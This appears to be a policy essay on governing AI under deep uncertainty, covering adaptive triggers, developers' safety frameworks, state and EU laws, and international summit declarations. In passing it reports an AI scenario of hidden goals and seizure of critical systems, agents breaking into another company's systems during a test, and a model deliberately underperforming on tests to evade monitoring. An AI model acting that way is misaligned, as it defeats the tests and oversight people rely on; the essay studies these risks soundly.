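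Nobody has a simulation of AI's overall effects on society that is good enough to test policies this way. Robalino and Lempert could at least require their model to match the energy market of 1995. Analysts have some data on how quickly people adopt AI and what tasks it can do, but none on how a society behaves once AI can do most of its intellectual work. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless recommends simulations to AI governance researchers because analysts can vary both the numbers in a model and its structure.

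Testing a policy against many simulated futures helps only with the uncertainties that analysts know about and include in the model. If a model has no mechanism by which AI agents copy themselves to other computers, it will never produce an outbreak of such agents, even in a million runs. A large number of runs can therefore make a policy look much better tested than it is.

Simulations are more trustworthy for narrower questions, such as how many AI models will cross a computing threshold each year or how long developers will have to wait for a test, because officials can check the answers within months and correct the simulation. For the largest dangers, a careful list of assumptions is probably less misleading than a simulation, because readers can see how few assumptions it contains.

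The results also depend on which futures the analysts include. In the invented example, internal use lasted between 0 and 12 months and the rule failed in 20% of futures. If the analysts had allowed up to 24 months and the failure rates inside and outside the box had stayed the same, the rule would have failed in about 25%. A minister could easily mistake either figure for the probability that the rule will fail.

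In most of the AI exercises, a fairly small group of specialists decides what to consider. A Canadian workshop described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* brought together about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. These experts may overlook the same things, and people who expect to lose their jobs to AI rarely take part. One easy remedy is to let opponents of a policy add futures in which they expect it to fail. The analysts still have to check that those futures are plausible, and they have to explain why they leave any out.

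### Are "no-regret" measures too weak?

When people can't agree about the future, they often recommend "no-regret" measures. Taken literally, the term means a policy that is the best available in every future. Hardly any policy qualifies, because even a cheap precaution wastes some money if the danger never appears. In practice, people use the term for measures that cost little and seem sensible in every future they have considered.

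In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought about 80 people together in the US Capitol to discuss measures that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI. The group's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists policy options that include government testing of AI systems, war games, sharing information with developers, a central office to coordinate agencies, and closer work with allies. These are sensible, and the case for them doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But none of them would by itself stop a developer from building or releasing a dangerous model.

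Better information won't help much if the people who receive it have strong reasons to ignore it, and this matters most in the worst futures. In Take-Off, the most extreme British scenario, a leading AI system hides its real goals and gains control of critical systems while people dismiss the warnings because they are racing their rivals. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as widely as they had in that scenario.

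Some emergency measures that people call no-regret could do considerable harm. Smith and colleagues use the term for responses that make sense whoever is behind an attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers may have compromised. Stronger defences are useful in almost any future, but isolating a data centre could cut off hospitals or banks that rely on it, and officials would regret that if the data centre turned out not to be compromised. The players worried that they didn't know the side effects of their emergency actions.

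Jackson (2026) makes a stronger case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that AI accidents may become routine and that a country which copes well with them could eventually gain more from AI than one that adopted it earlier. Across four hypothetical futures, resilience becomes more valuable as the accidents become more serious. But Jackson assumes large benefits from AI in all four and deliberately places them between "radical abundance" and catastrophe. The argument supports spending on resilience in futures between those extremes, but doesn't show that resilience would be enough in a catastrophe.

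Considering only measures that nobody will regret can also exclude the ones that would do the most good. Suppose a package of cheap measures costs 1 and prevents 30% of a loss of 100, while a strict licensing system costs 10 and prevents 90%. If the danger has a 20% chance of appearing, the package has an expected gain of $0.2\times30-1=5$ and the licensing system $0.2\times90-10=8$. Licensing is better whenever the chance is above 15%, but an official who considers only no-regret measures would reject it because it wastes 10 if the danger never appears.

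A cheap measure does more good when it makes a stronger one available sooner. Suppose a government would need 12 months to pass an emergency law allowing it to halt dangerous AI training, but only one month if it had already drafted the law and trained the staff. The preparation helps if the government gets between one and 12 months' warning. With less than a month's warning, even the prepared government would act too late unless the law were already in force.

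## Writing rules that change as evidence arrives

A government that has drafted an emergency law still has to decide when to use it. If ministers wait until a crisis to decide, they will be arguing about what the evidence means while the danger grows. With planned adaptation, they settle as much as they can beforehand. They take a first action now, choose signposts to monitor, and set triggers, which are signpost levels at which they will take a further action agreed in advance. They also set a date to review the whole arrangement in case they picked the wrong signposts.

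For example, a ministry might begin by requiring AI developers to report their test results. It could track the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete (the signpost) and require licences for new models once that length reaches a set level (the trigger). A review every two years would let the ministry replace the signpost if task length stopped being a good guide to danger.

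*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts and triggers, taken from an approach that grew out of Assumption-Based Planning, with a way to work out which actions can follow which. Planners define success in measurable terms, then test each possible action in many simulated futures to find its "sell-by date", when it no longer meets the target. The date differs between futures, and a rough answer is enough, such as 50 years on average and 40 at the earliest. If the next action takes 30 years to prepare, cautious planners have to choose it by year 10. The planners then draw the options like a metro map, on which each line is an action and the stations show where they can switch to another.

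Their example is the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They estimated that existing policy would meet its targets for about 30 years and modest improvements would add another ten. After that, the government could let the lake rise with the sea, which would store more water for droughts but require higher dikes. It could instead keep the lake at its present level and pump the excess into the sea, but that would rule out raising the lake to store more water. Planners can see such dead ends on the map before anyone builds anything. In AI policy, letting a developer publish a model's weights is such a dead end.

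Haasnoot and colleagues call their Dutch exercise a first tentative test, and they made many simplifying assumptions. Flood planning in London is better evidence, because planners have monitored their signposts for a decade and revised the plan.

### Seventy closures a year

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that close to keep high tides out of London. Planning and building it and the associated defences took 30 years after the floods of 1953, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008). The paper describes how planners for the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, decide when to start the next round of works. The planners need to know the level of an indicator at which new defences must be in place, how fast the indicator is changing, and how long planning and construction will take.

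One indicator is how often the barrier closes, which the plan limits to 70 times a year. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that closing the barrier too often prevents proper maintenance and makes the gates less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the Agency leave the gates open on more high tides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual closures rise by two each year and raising the walls takes 15 years. The Agency then has to decide whether to raise them by the time closures reach $70-2\times15=40$ a year. If closures might rise by three each year, it should decide at 25.

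The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the Thames Estuary 2100 plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The plan's first full update, in 2023, changed several dates. The table draws on the Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and on *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Reason |
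|---|---|---|---|
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 | The barrier is closing more often |
| Choose what will replace or upgrade the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 | Planning and approval need more time |
| Have the choice in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 | Sea level is rising about as fast as expected |
| Plan higher walls downstream, due in 2040 | 5 years | 10 to 15 years | The Agency revised its estimate |

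The planners brought the date for the upstream walls forward by 15 years because of the number of closures. Had they monitored only the sea level, they would not have changed it. The other changes came from better estimates of lead time. The original plan left 20 years between choosing the barrier's successor and needing it. The new plan leaves 30, which is how long the original barrier took.

The Environment Agency has also divided the largest decision into smaller ones. Its *What needs to be done across the estuary* schedules a list of the necessary steps for 2025 and a review of the options for 2030, ten years before the final choice. Until then all seven options remain open, partly because a new study found that their costs and benefits differ less than the Agency had thought.

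This is encouraging evidence for planned adaptation, but flood planners have an easier job than AI regulators. They know roughly how high a wall has to be, they can measure the tide accurately, and nobody profits from misreporting it. They also have decades to respond because the sea rises slowly.

### Lead time when capabilities double

In the example of the barrier, the planners subtract, because closures rise by the same number each year. AI capabilities have tended to double over a fixed period, so officials have to divide. If a capability doubles every $d$ months, a response takes $L$ months, and the capability becomes dangerous at level $D$, they must start no later than

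$$\text{trigger}=\frac{D}{2^{L/d}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous once it can complete software tasks that take an expert 160 hours, or about a working month.

| Time to respond | Trigger if length doubles every 7 months | Trigger if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 hours (a factor of 11) | 2.5 hours (a factor of 64) |
| 12 months | 49 hours (3.3) | 20 hours (8) |
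| 3 months | 119 hours (1.3) | 95 hours (1.7) |

By METR's November estimate, the best models could already complete tasks of about 40 hours. A government that needs two years to pass and apply a law has missed its trigger at either pace. Going from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings, so a law begun now would take effect 10 months after models reached 160 hours at the slower pace, and 16 months after at the faster one.

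Choosing the wrong trend would have had the same effect. A government that trusted the seven-month trend would have set its trigger at 15 hours, begun work in about spring 2026 and finished in spring 2028. At the latest estimated pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach 160 hours in mid-2027, before that work is finished.

Granting officials the necessary powers in advance could cut the response time to three months. The trigger would then be much closer to the dangerous level, so officials would interfere with fewer harmless models. They would also rely less on the forecast. With a two-year response, the slower trend's trigger is six times the faster trend's, but with a three-month response it is only a quarter higher. Advisers who disagree about the pace of AI could probably agree on a trigger of 95 hours.

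But $L$ has to include the time it takes to notice the change. If officials test models every six months, a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. A three-month response could then end up to nine months after the model passed the trigger. At the faster pace, raising $L$ to nine months lowers the trigger from 95 hours to about 34, which the best models have probably passed. Measurement error also matters, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the faster pace.

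A minister given advance power to halt AI training could use it against a company for unrelated reasons, and a false alarm could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. Legislators can reduce these risks by giving the power an expiry date and letting companies appeal. They can also set an early trigger for cheap preparations, such as hiring testers, and a later one for the expensive action, as the Thames planners do in effect.

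### Who has promised what

Most existing triggers for AI are in frameworks that developers wrote themselves. These frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that commits to improving security, restricting a model's release and monitoring its use in real time if the model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons such as pathogens or nerve agents. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed.

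Regulators usually rely on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and a 2023 American executive order, which required reports above $10^{26}$. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A trigger that one official can easily adjust may therefore also be easy to abolish.

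Three American states have since passed laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes its duties and penalties. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect then, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require independent audits. The company entries in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and each entry shows only one of the several triggers in that company's policy.

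| Rule | Signpost | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Automation of AI research | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, an outside review of its risk report | Its chief executive and a designated officer |
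| OpenAI's framework | Hacking ability | "Critical": a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Its leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| EU AI Act | Computing power used in training | More than $10^{25}$ operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission |
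| California's SB 53 | Computing power, company revenue, incidents | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million a year; a critical safety incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | The developer writes the framework and the state enforces it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Company revenue, incidents | A frontier developer with more than $500 million a year; a critical safety incident | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The developer writes the framework and the state can fine it |
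| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer's status | Counting as a large frontier developer | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Outside auditors |

California's law doesn't name any capability at which a developer must stop. It leaves that to the developer's own framework, which the developer can change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Incident reports come only after an incident has happened, though they may give warning of the next one.

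The laws differ in how easily officials can update them. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on the model's capabilities. The EU's law is therefore the most adaptable of the four, though the Commission still needs time to draft an amendment and consult on it.

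### The first Critical model

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking under its framework. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standards, while work that met them continued.

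On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The short pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

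The commitment affected what OpenAI did. The company accepted delays to its most valuable work, and its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It initially offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that most frameworks neglect who may obtain a dangerous capability.

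But OpenAI did much of the preparation after the trigger had been met. Its April 2025 framework called for a halt at Critical until the company had specified suitable safeguards, so OpenAI had almost 16 months to specify them. A model first reached an earlier trigger, called High, for hacking in February 2026, which gave the company about six months' warning. Work on any safeguard that takes longer than that to build would have had to start earlier.

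OpenAI itself also decided that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. In its tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the framework doesn't set a passing percentage.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour. A requirement covering every run is less convenient than a trigger, but it still works when nobody notices that a model has become dangerous.

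### How triggers fail

A trigger is only as reliable as the test it depends on. Anthropic's published list of its own lapses in 2024 includes tests that left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. More recent models can also hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

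Testing more often solves only part of this problem. Suppose each test has an even chance of missing a dangerous capability and developers test every six months. If the misses are independent, the average extra delay is six months, during which a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.8. But if the model deliberately underperforms, the same test may miss the capability every time. To address this, OpenAI's framework lets the company assume the highest level of ability that the evidence allows. Acting when nobody can rule out a capability, as OpenAI did with Astra, also reduces the danger of missed capabilities, though it causes more false alarms.

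Some triggers go off too late even when the measurements are right. One sign of Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is AI progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If the company waited three months to confirm the speed-up, AI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the company acted. The framework also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but testing for it is difficult.

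As training becomes more efficient, capable models can fall below a compute threshold, as in the earlier example of a $10^{26}$ rule. If efficiency has tripled each year since the AI Act came into force in August 2024, the Commission would have to lower its threshold from $10^{25}$ to about $8\times10^{23}$ operations to keep covering the same abilities. But that would add many models that are now unremarkable, and companies would understandably press for a higher threshold so that the rule covers only the most capable ones.

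The EU's threshold counts only the computing power used in training, so it also misses the gains from letting a model reason for longer. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less training than before.

Companies may rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. One of its thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that it was getting harder to be confident about that. Two weeks later the company published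 version 3.0 of the policy, which removed both the threshold and the implied promise to pause.

The new threshold, AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one, is much harder to reach, and Anthropic has clarified or revised it twice. In April it explained that AI progress itself had to double, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it ruled out cases in which progress stays steady but would have been much slower without AI's help. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

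Anthropic has serious reasons for these changes. It argues that if one careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and that lists of safeguards written years ahead proved too rigid. It kept its existing protections, and the new policy requires regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some cases. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have been so expensive. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that they had already doubted Anthropic would keep.

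Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it was badly written or because it was about to become expensive. Revisions can also make a policy stricter. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it, and the new safeguards are tougher than the old ones. A regulator could let companies tighten thresholds freely but require outside approval to loosen one that a current model might reach. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

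Some commitments don't specify an action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from an earlier Anthropic policy about capabilities that could pose serious risks, but for which the company did not yet know the threshold or the safeguards. Anthropic was honest about this, but a company can't rehearse a response before writing it.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules are a good example of a response that people can practise. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour by a model. If a critical security boundary seems to have been breached, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The rules set out who decides, how long they have and what happens if they remain unsure. Few of the larger triggers are as clear about what happens if people remain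 unsure, which matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Plans that nobody else has seen

Even a well-rehearsed plan can go wrong if it conflicts with someone else's. Suppose AI agents start attacking computer networks. The developer may plan to shut down the model, while a hospital relies on the same model and the government plans to use it to find the attackers. Each plan makes sense alone, but they can't all work, and the three organisations may discover this only during the attack.

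Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies have concentrated on preventing disasters and neglected to plan what everyone should do when prevention fails. The triggers in their policies mostly cover one type of danger at a time and lead to action inside one company. They leave out, for example, a model that escapes onto other computers but can't improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the escape is. Mengesha blames the neglect on incentives, because a company that keeps staff and equipment ready for an emergency pays the whole cost while others get most of the benefit.

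Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud computing companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for them, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and the participants would practise them together. To encourage good plans, the government could offer access to public computing power or lighter regulation. It could also require a bond that an organisation would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

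Nuclear safety and public health already have parts of such a system. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an accident, and international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. These systems developed over decades, with experience of real emergencies. Mengesha thinks there may not be that much time for AI, and proposes starting with a single country or a few willing companies.

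Mengesha also cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players don't know how much they need to contribute, cooperation collapses, even among people who want to cooperate. This supports the worry about uncertain thresholds, but participants in a registry would learn only one another's plans and would be no more certain where the dangerous threshold lies. A registry may still help, because people are more willing to prepare when they expect others to.

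Anthropic's experience shows a weakness in the bond. A company that loses money whenever it fails to act on its own trigger has a reason to write a vague trigger or one that will almost never be met. Mengesha recognises that organisations might file impressive plans they can't carry out, officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation, and companies might influence the choice of emergencies. A registry without bonds would avoid the incentive to write weak triggers and would still expose conflicts like the one over the hospital's model. It would also be cheap enough to try before anyone has much evidence that it works.

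### The cost of rules that keep changing

Companies reasonably complain that they can't plan around rules that change every few months. OpenAI said the cost and delay of its August changes were great. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not continue affected work until the work met the new requirements. OpenAI chose these changes itself, so a regulator should expect stronger objections to changes it imposes.

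Frequent testing also takes time away from improving the tests. Anthropic's original policy required new tests every three months, but the company found that its teams were concentrating on meeting the deadline instead of improving the tests, so it extended the interval to six months. The original policy had also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, measured in the computing power and efficiency that go into training. Anthropic dropped the margin because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be. If computing power and efficiency together grow ninefold a year, as in an illustration Anthropic uses, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, and waiting six months between tests would use up most of it.

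Frequent revisions can also damage trust. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Many of the changes were small and some added outside scrutiny, but Williams and Freund report that the largest revision led some people to lose confidence in the company's commitments.

A rule change costs a company much less if the company can see it coming. Suppose a developer can build a testing system for today's rule for $20 million, or one that would also satisfy a stricter rule for $25 million. If it builds the cheaper system and the stricter rule arrives, it has to spend another $20 million on a replacement. The $25 million system therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of the stricter rule is above 25%. The developer can make this calculation only if it knows what the stricter rule would require and what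 would trigger it. Ramsbottom and Reeder similarly recommend building flood walls on foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later.

Regulators usually give companies time to comply with a new rule, which delays the response. If officials wait for the trigger and then allow 12 months' notice, a capability that doubles every four months becomes eight times greater before anyone has to comply. To compensate, they would have to set the trigger eight times lower, which would burden many more harmless models. They can avoid much of this trade-off by publishing the stricter rule now, together with its trigger. Companies can then prepare before the trigger is reached, and officials can enforce the rule soon afterwards.

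## Showing that a risk is shared across nations

A trigger binds only the companies within a government's reach. Britain could write excellent rules for frontier AI and still suffer harm from a model trained in California or Beijing. To protect against such a model, British ministers have to persuade other governments, and since 2023 they have often argued that countries share the risk.

People who say a risk is shared across nations may be making any of at least four claims. They may mean that harm would cross borders, that any of several countries could cause it, that every country would gain from joint restraint, or that all countries are responsible for preventing it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

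### Four claims in one phrase

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Harm would cross borders | A route by which the damage travels, and an estimate of how much each country would suffer |
| Any of several countries could cause it | Signs that developers in several countries have the necessary capability, or soon will |
| Every country would gain from joint restraint | For each country, a comparison of what restraint costs it with the harm it avoids |
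| All countries bear responsibility | Facts about who creates the danger, who profits from it and who can reduce it, plus a principle for dividing the duty |

Pollution of the Rhine shows that some of the claims can be true without the others. For much of the twentieth century, potash mines in Alsace dumped salt into the river, which harmed Dutch farms and waterworks downstream. The harm crossed borders, but Dutch restraint could not reduce the pollution from French mines, and France had little to gain from stopping. In 1976 the countries along the river agreed to divide the cost of reducing the salt. The Netherlands took on 34% and France 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that polluters should pay.

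Several countries may also be able to cause the same kind of harm, each within its own borders. Many governments could buy a faulty AI system for deciding welfare claims, but each would hurt mainly its own citizens. Countries that compete for data centres by offering tax breaks would all keep more revenue if they agreed to stop, although no damage crosses a border. A rich country may have a duty to help after a distant earthquake that it did not cause and that does not affect it.

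### What each country would gain

Joint gain is usually the hardest claim to establish, because it depends on what each country would give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI accident would do 100 units of damage to each of three countries. The chance of an accident is 10% if developers carry on as they are and 2% if they all adopt strict safeguards, so joint restraint reduces each country's expected loss by 8 units. Country A leads in AI, B is trying to catch up, and C builds no frontier AI and buys what it needs from the other two.

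| Country | Expected loss avoided | Cost of joint restraint | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leading developer | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| B, the developer trying to catch up | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C, the buyer | 8 | 9 | −1 |

C gives up the most under the agreement because AI tools for its clinics and schools would arrive later and cost more. C could not have caused the accident and would suffer as much from it as A and B, but the agreement would still leave it worse off. If A also gave C cheaper access to AI, which would leave A worse off by 2 and C better off by 2, all three countries would gain from the agreement.

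Unequal exposure can make an agreement easier. If C lost 150 because its hospitals and computer networks coped badly with the accident, restraint would save it 12 and leave it 3 better off. The best reason for poor countries to want restraint may be that they would suffer more, which critics often raise as an objection to talk of shared risk.

Nobody knows the real equivalents of the 10% and the 2%, but each government can still work out how far restraint would have to lower the chance for it to gain. With a loss of 100, A gains if the chance falls by more than 3 percentage points, B if it falls by more than 6, and C if it falls by more than 9. If an advocate can defend a fall of only 5 points, the argument should persuade A but not B or C.

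### The summit declarations

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". "Inherently international" most naturally means that harm would cross borders. To conclude from this that countries should cooperate, one also needs an argument about what each country would gain, as the Rhine dispute shows.

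The signatories cited no evidence for either half, and conceded that people do not fully understand what frontier models can do. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where harm could plainly spread between countries because computer networks and infections cross borders. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. They wrote that everyone has a role in making AI safe, but that the developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The declaration's main value was probably political, because the United States and China both signed it.

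In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described "severe risks" from models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight. Their statement makes the clearest case of any summit text that harm would cross borders, because it names dangers that could plausibly spread. The ministers did not estimate how likely those dangers were or compare what different countries would give up by exercising restraint. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

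The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its signatories, including China and India, prioritized wider access to AI and closing digital divides. Unequal access is a problem in many countries, but it isn't a danger that spreads from one to another. The United States and Britain declined to sign, and the British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security.

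A year later, participants at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi declared that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Their declaration makes none of the four claims and does not contain the word "risk". It mentions security mainly to support voluntary measures led by industry and a voluntary collection of technical resources. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that the countries had called AI "a shared global responsibility", but that phrase isn't in the declaration.

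The list of countries endorsing the New Delhi declaration has since grown to 87, including the United States, China and Britain, and the European Union and a UN agricultural fund have also endorsed it. The number of countries signing has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the statements about risk have disappeared. Each host chose the theme of its own summit, so this change doesn't show that governments have stopped believing in the danger. But a British minister can't cite the New Delhi declaration as proof that 87 countries accept a shared risk from AI.

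### The UN panel's evidence

In 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The report starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This assumes that harm would cross borders, and the report's evidence for that is much stronger for some dangers than for others.

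The case that a risk is shared across nations is strongest for attacks on computers, because many countries use the same software. Early in 2026, AI models found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and in April 2026, with AI's help, they fixed 423. Anyone who finds such a flaw first can attack users in every country until they install the repair.

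Pathogens can clearly spread from one country to another, but it is less clear how likely this is to happen. The panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise people need to make biological agents, and that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

The evidence on jobs, by contrast, suggests a risk that varies by country. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish studies found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can produce different results under different institutions. If so, many countries may face job losses separately, and they can learn from one another without a treaty. International competition could still spread some of the losses across borders.

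The panel also gives figures on which countries could cause the most serious harm. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. Very few countries could therefore be the first to build the most dangerous model.

That may not hold for long after the model appears. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reports estimates that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If developers keep publishing weights, a danger that only a few American and Chinese companies can create at first could be within reach of thousands of groups a year later. A government that wants to show that many countries could cause the harm should therefore say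 when they could do so, and whether they would do it by building a model or by misusing a copy.

The panel says that international action on shared standards "could mitigate risks by avoiding the race to the bottom". This is plausible, but the panel doesn't estimate what each country would give up by adopting the standards. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, went further than the report and said the risks are already "too high", according to UN News (2026). That judgement depends on how much risk is acceptable, which scientific evidence alone can't determine.

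### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In its notice of the meeting, the United Nations (2026) said of AI's opportunities and risks that "No country can address either alone." This is much truer of Kenya than of the United States, which could impose safety rules on most of the leading developers by itself. Even the United States couldn't remove the danger posed by Chinese models, but it could change the world's exposure to AI risks more than most other countries combined.

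The UN invited all 193 member states to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary included closing global divides in AI, building capacity and protecting children.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An official who cites the consultations as evidence of worldwide concern about safety should therefore add that the concern came mainly from outside governments.

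The dialogue's future is also less secure than the panel's. The panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more meeting of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham called on G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact's core principle, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

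Burnham proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good, for example in science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham said that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point", which amounts to claiming that every country is exposed. His main evidence was the AI Security Institute's letter about AI that helps to build its successors. According to Inc. Russia, the letter reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. This is good evidence that AI is doing more AI research. It doesn't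 show how a loss of control inside an American company would harm people in India or Brazil, so Burnham still needs to explain how the harm would spread.

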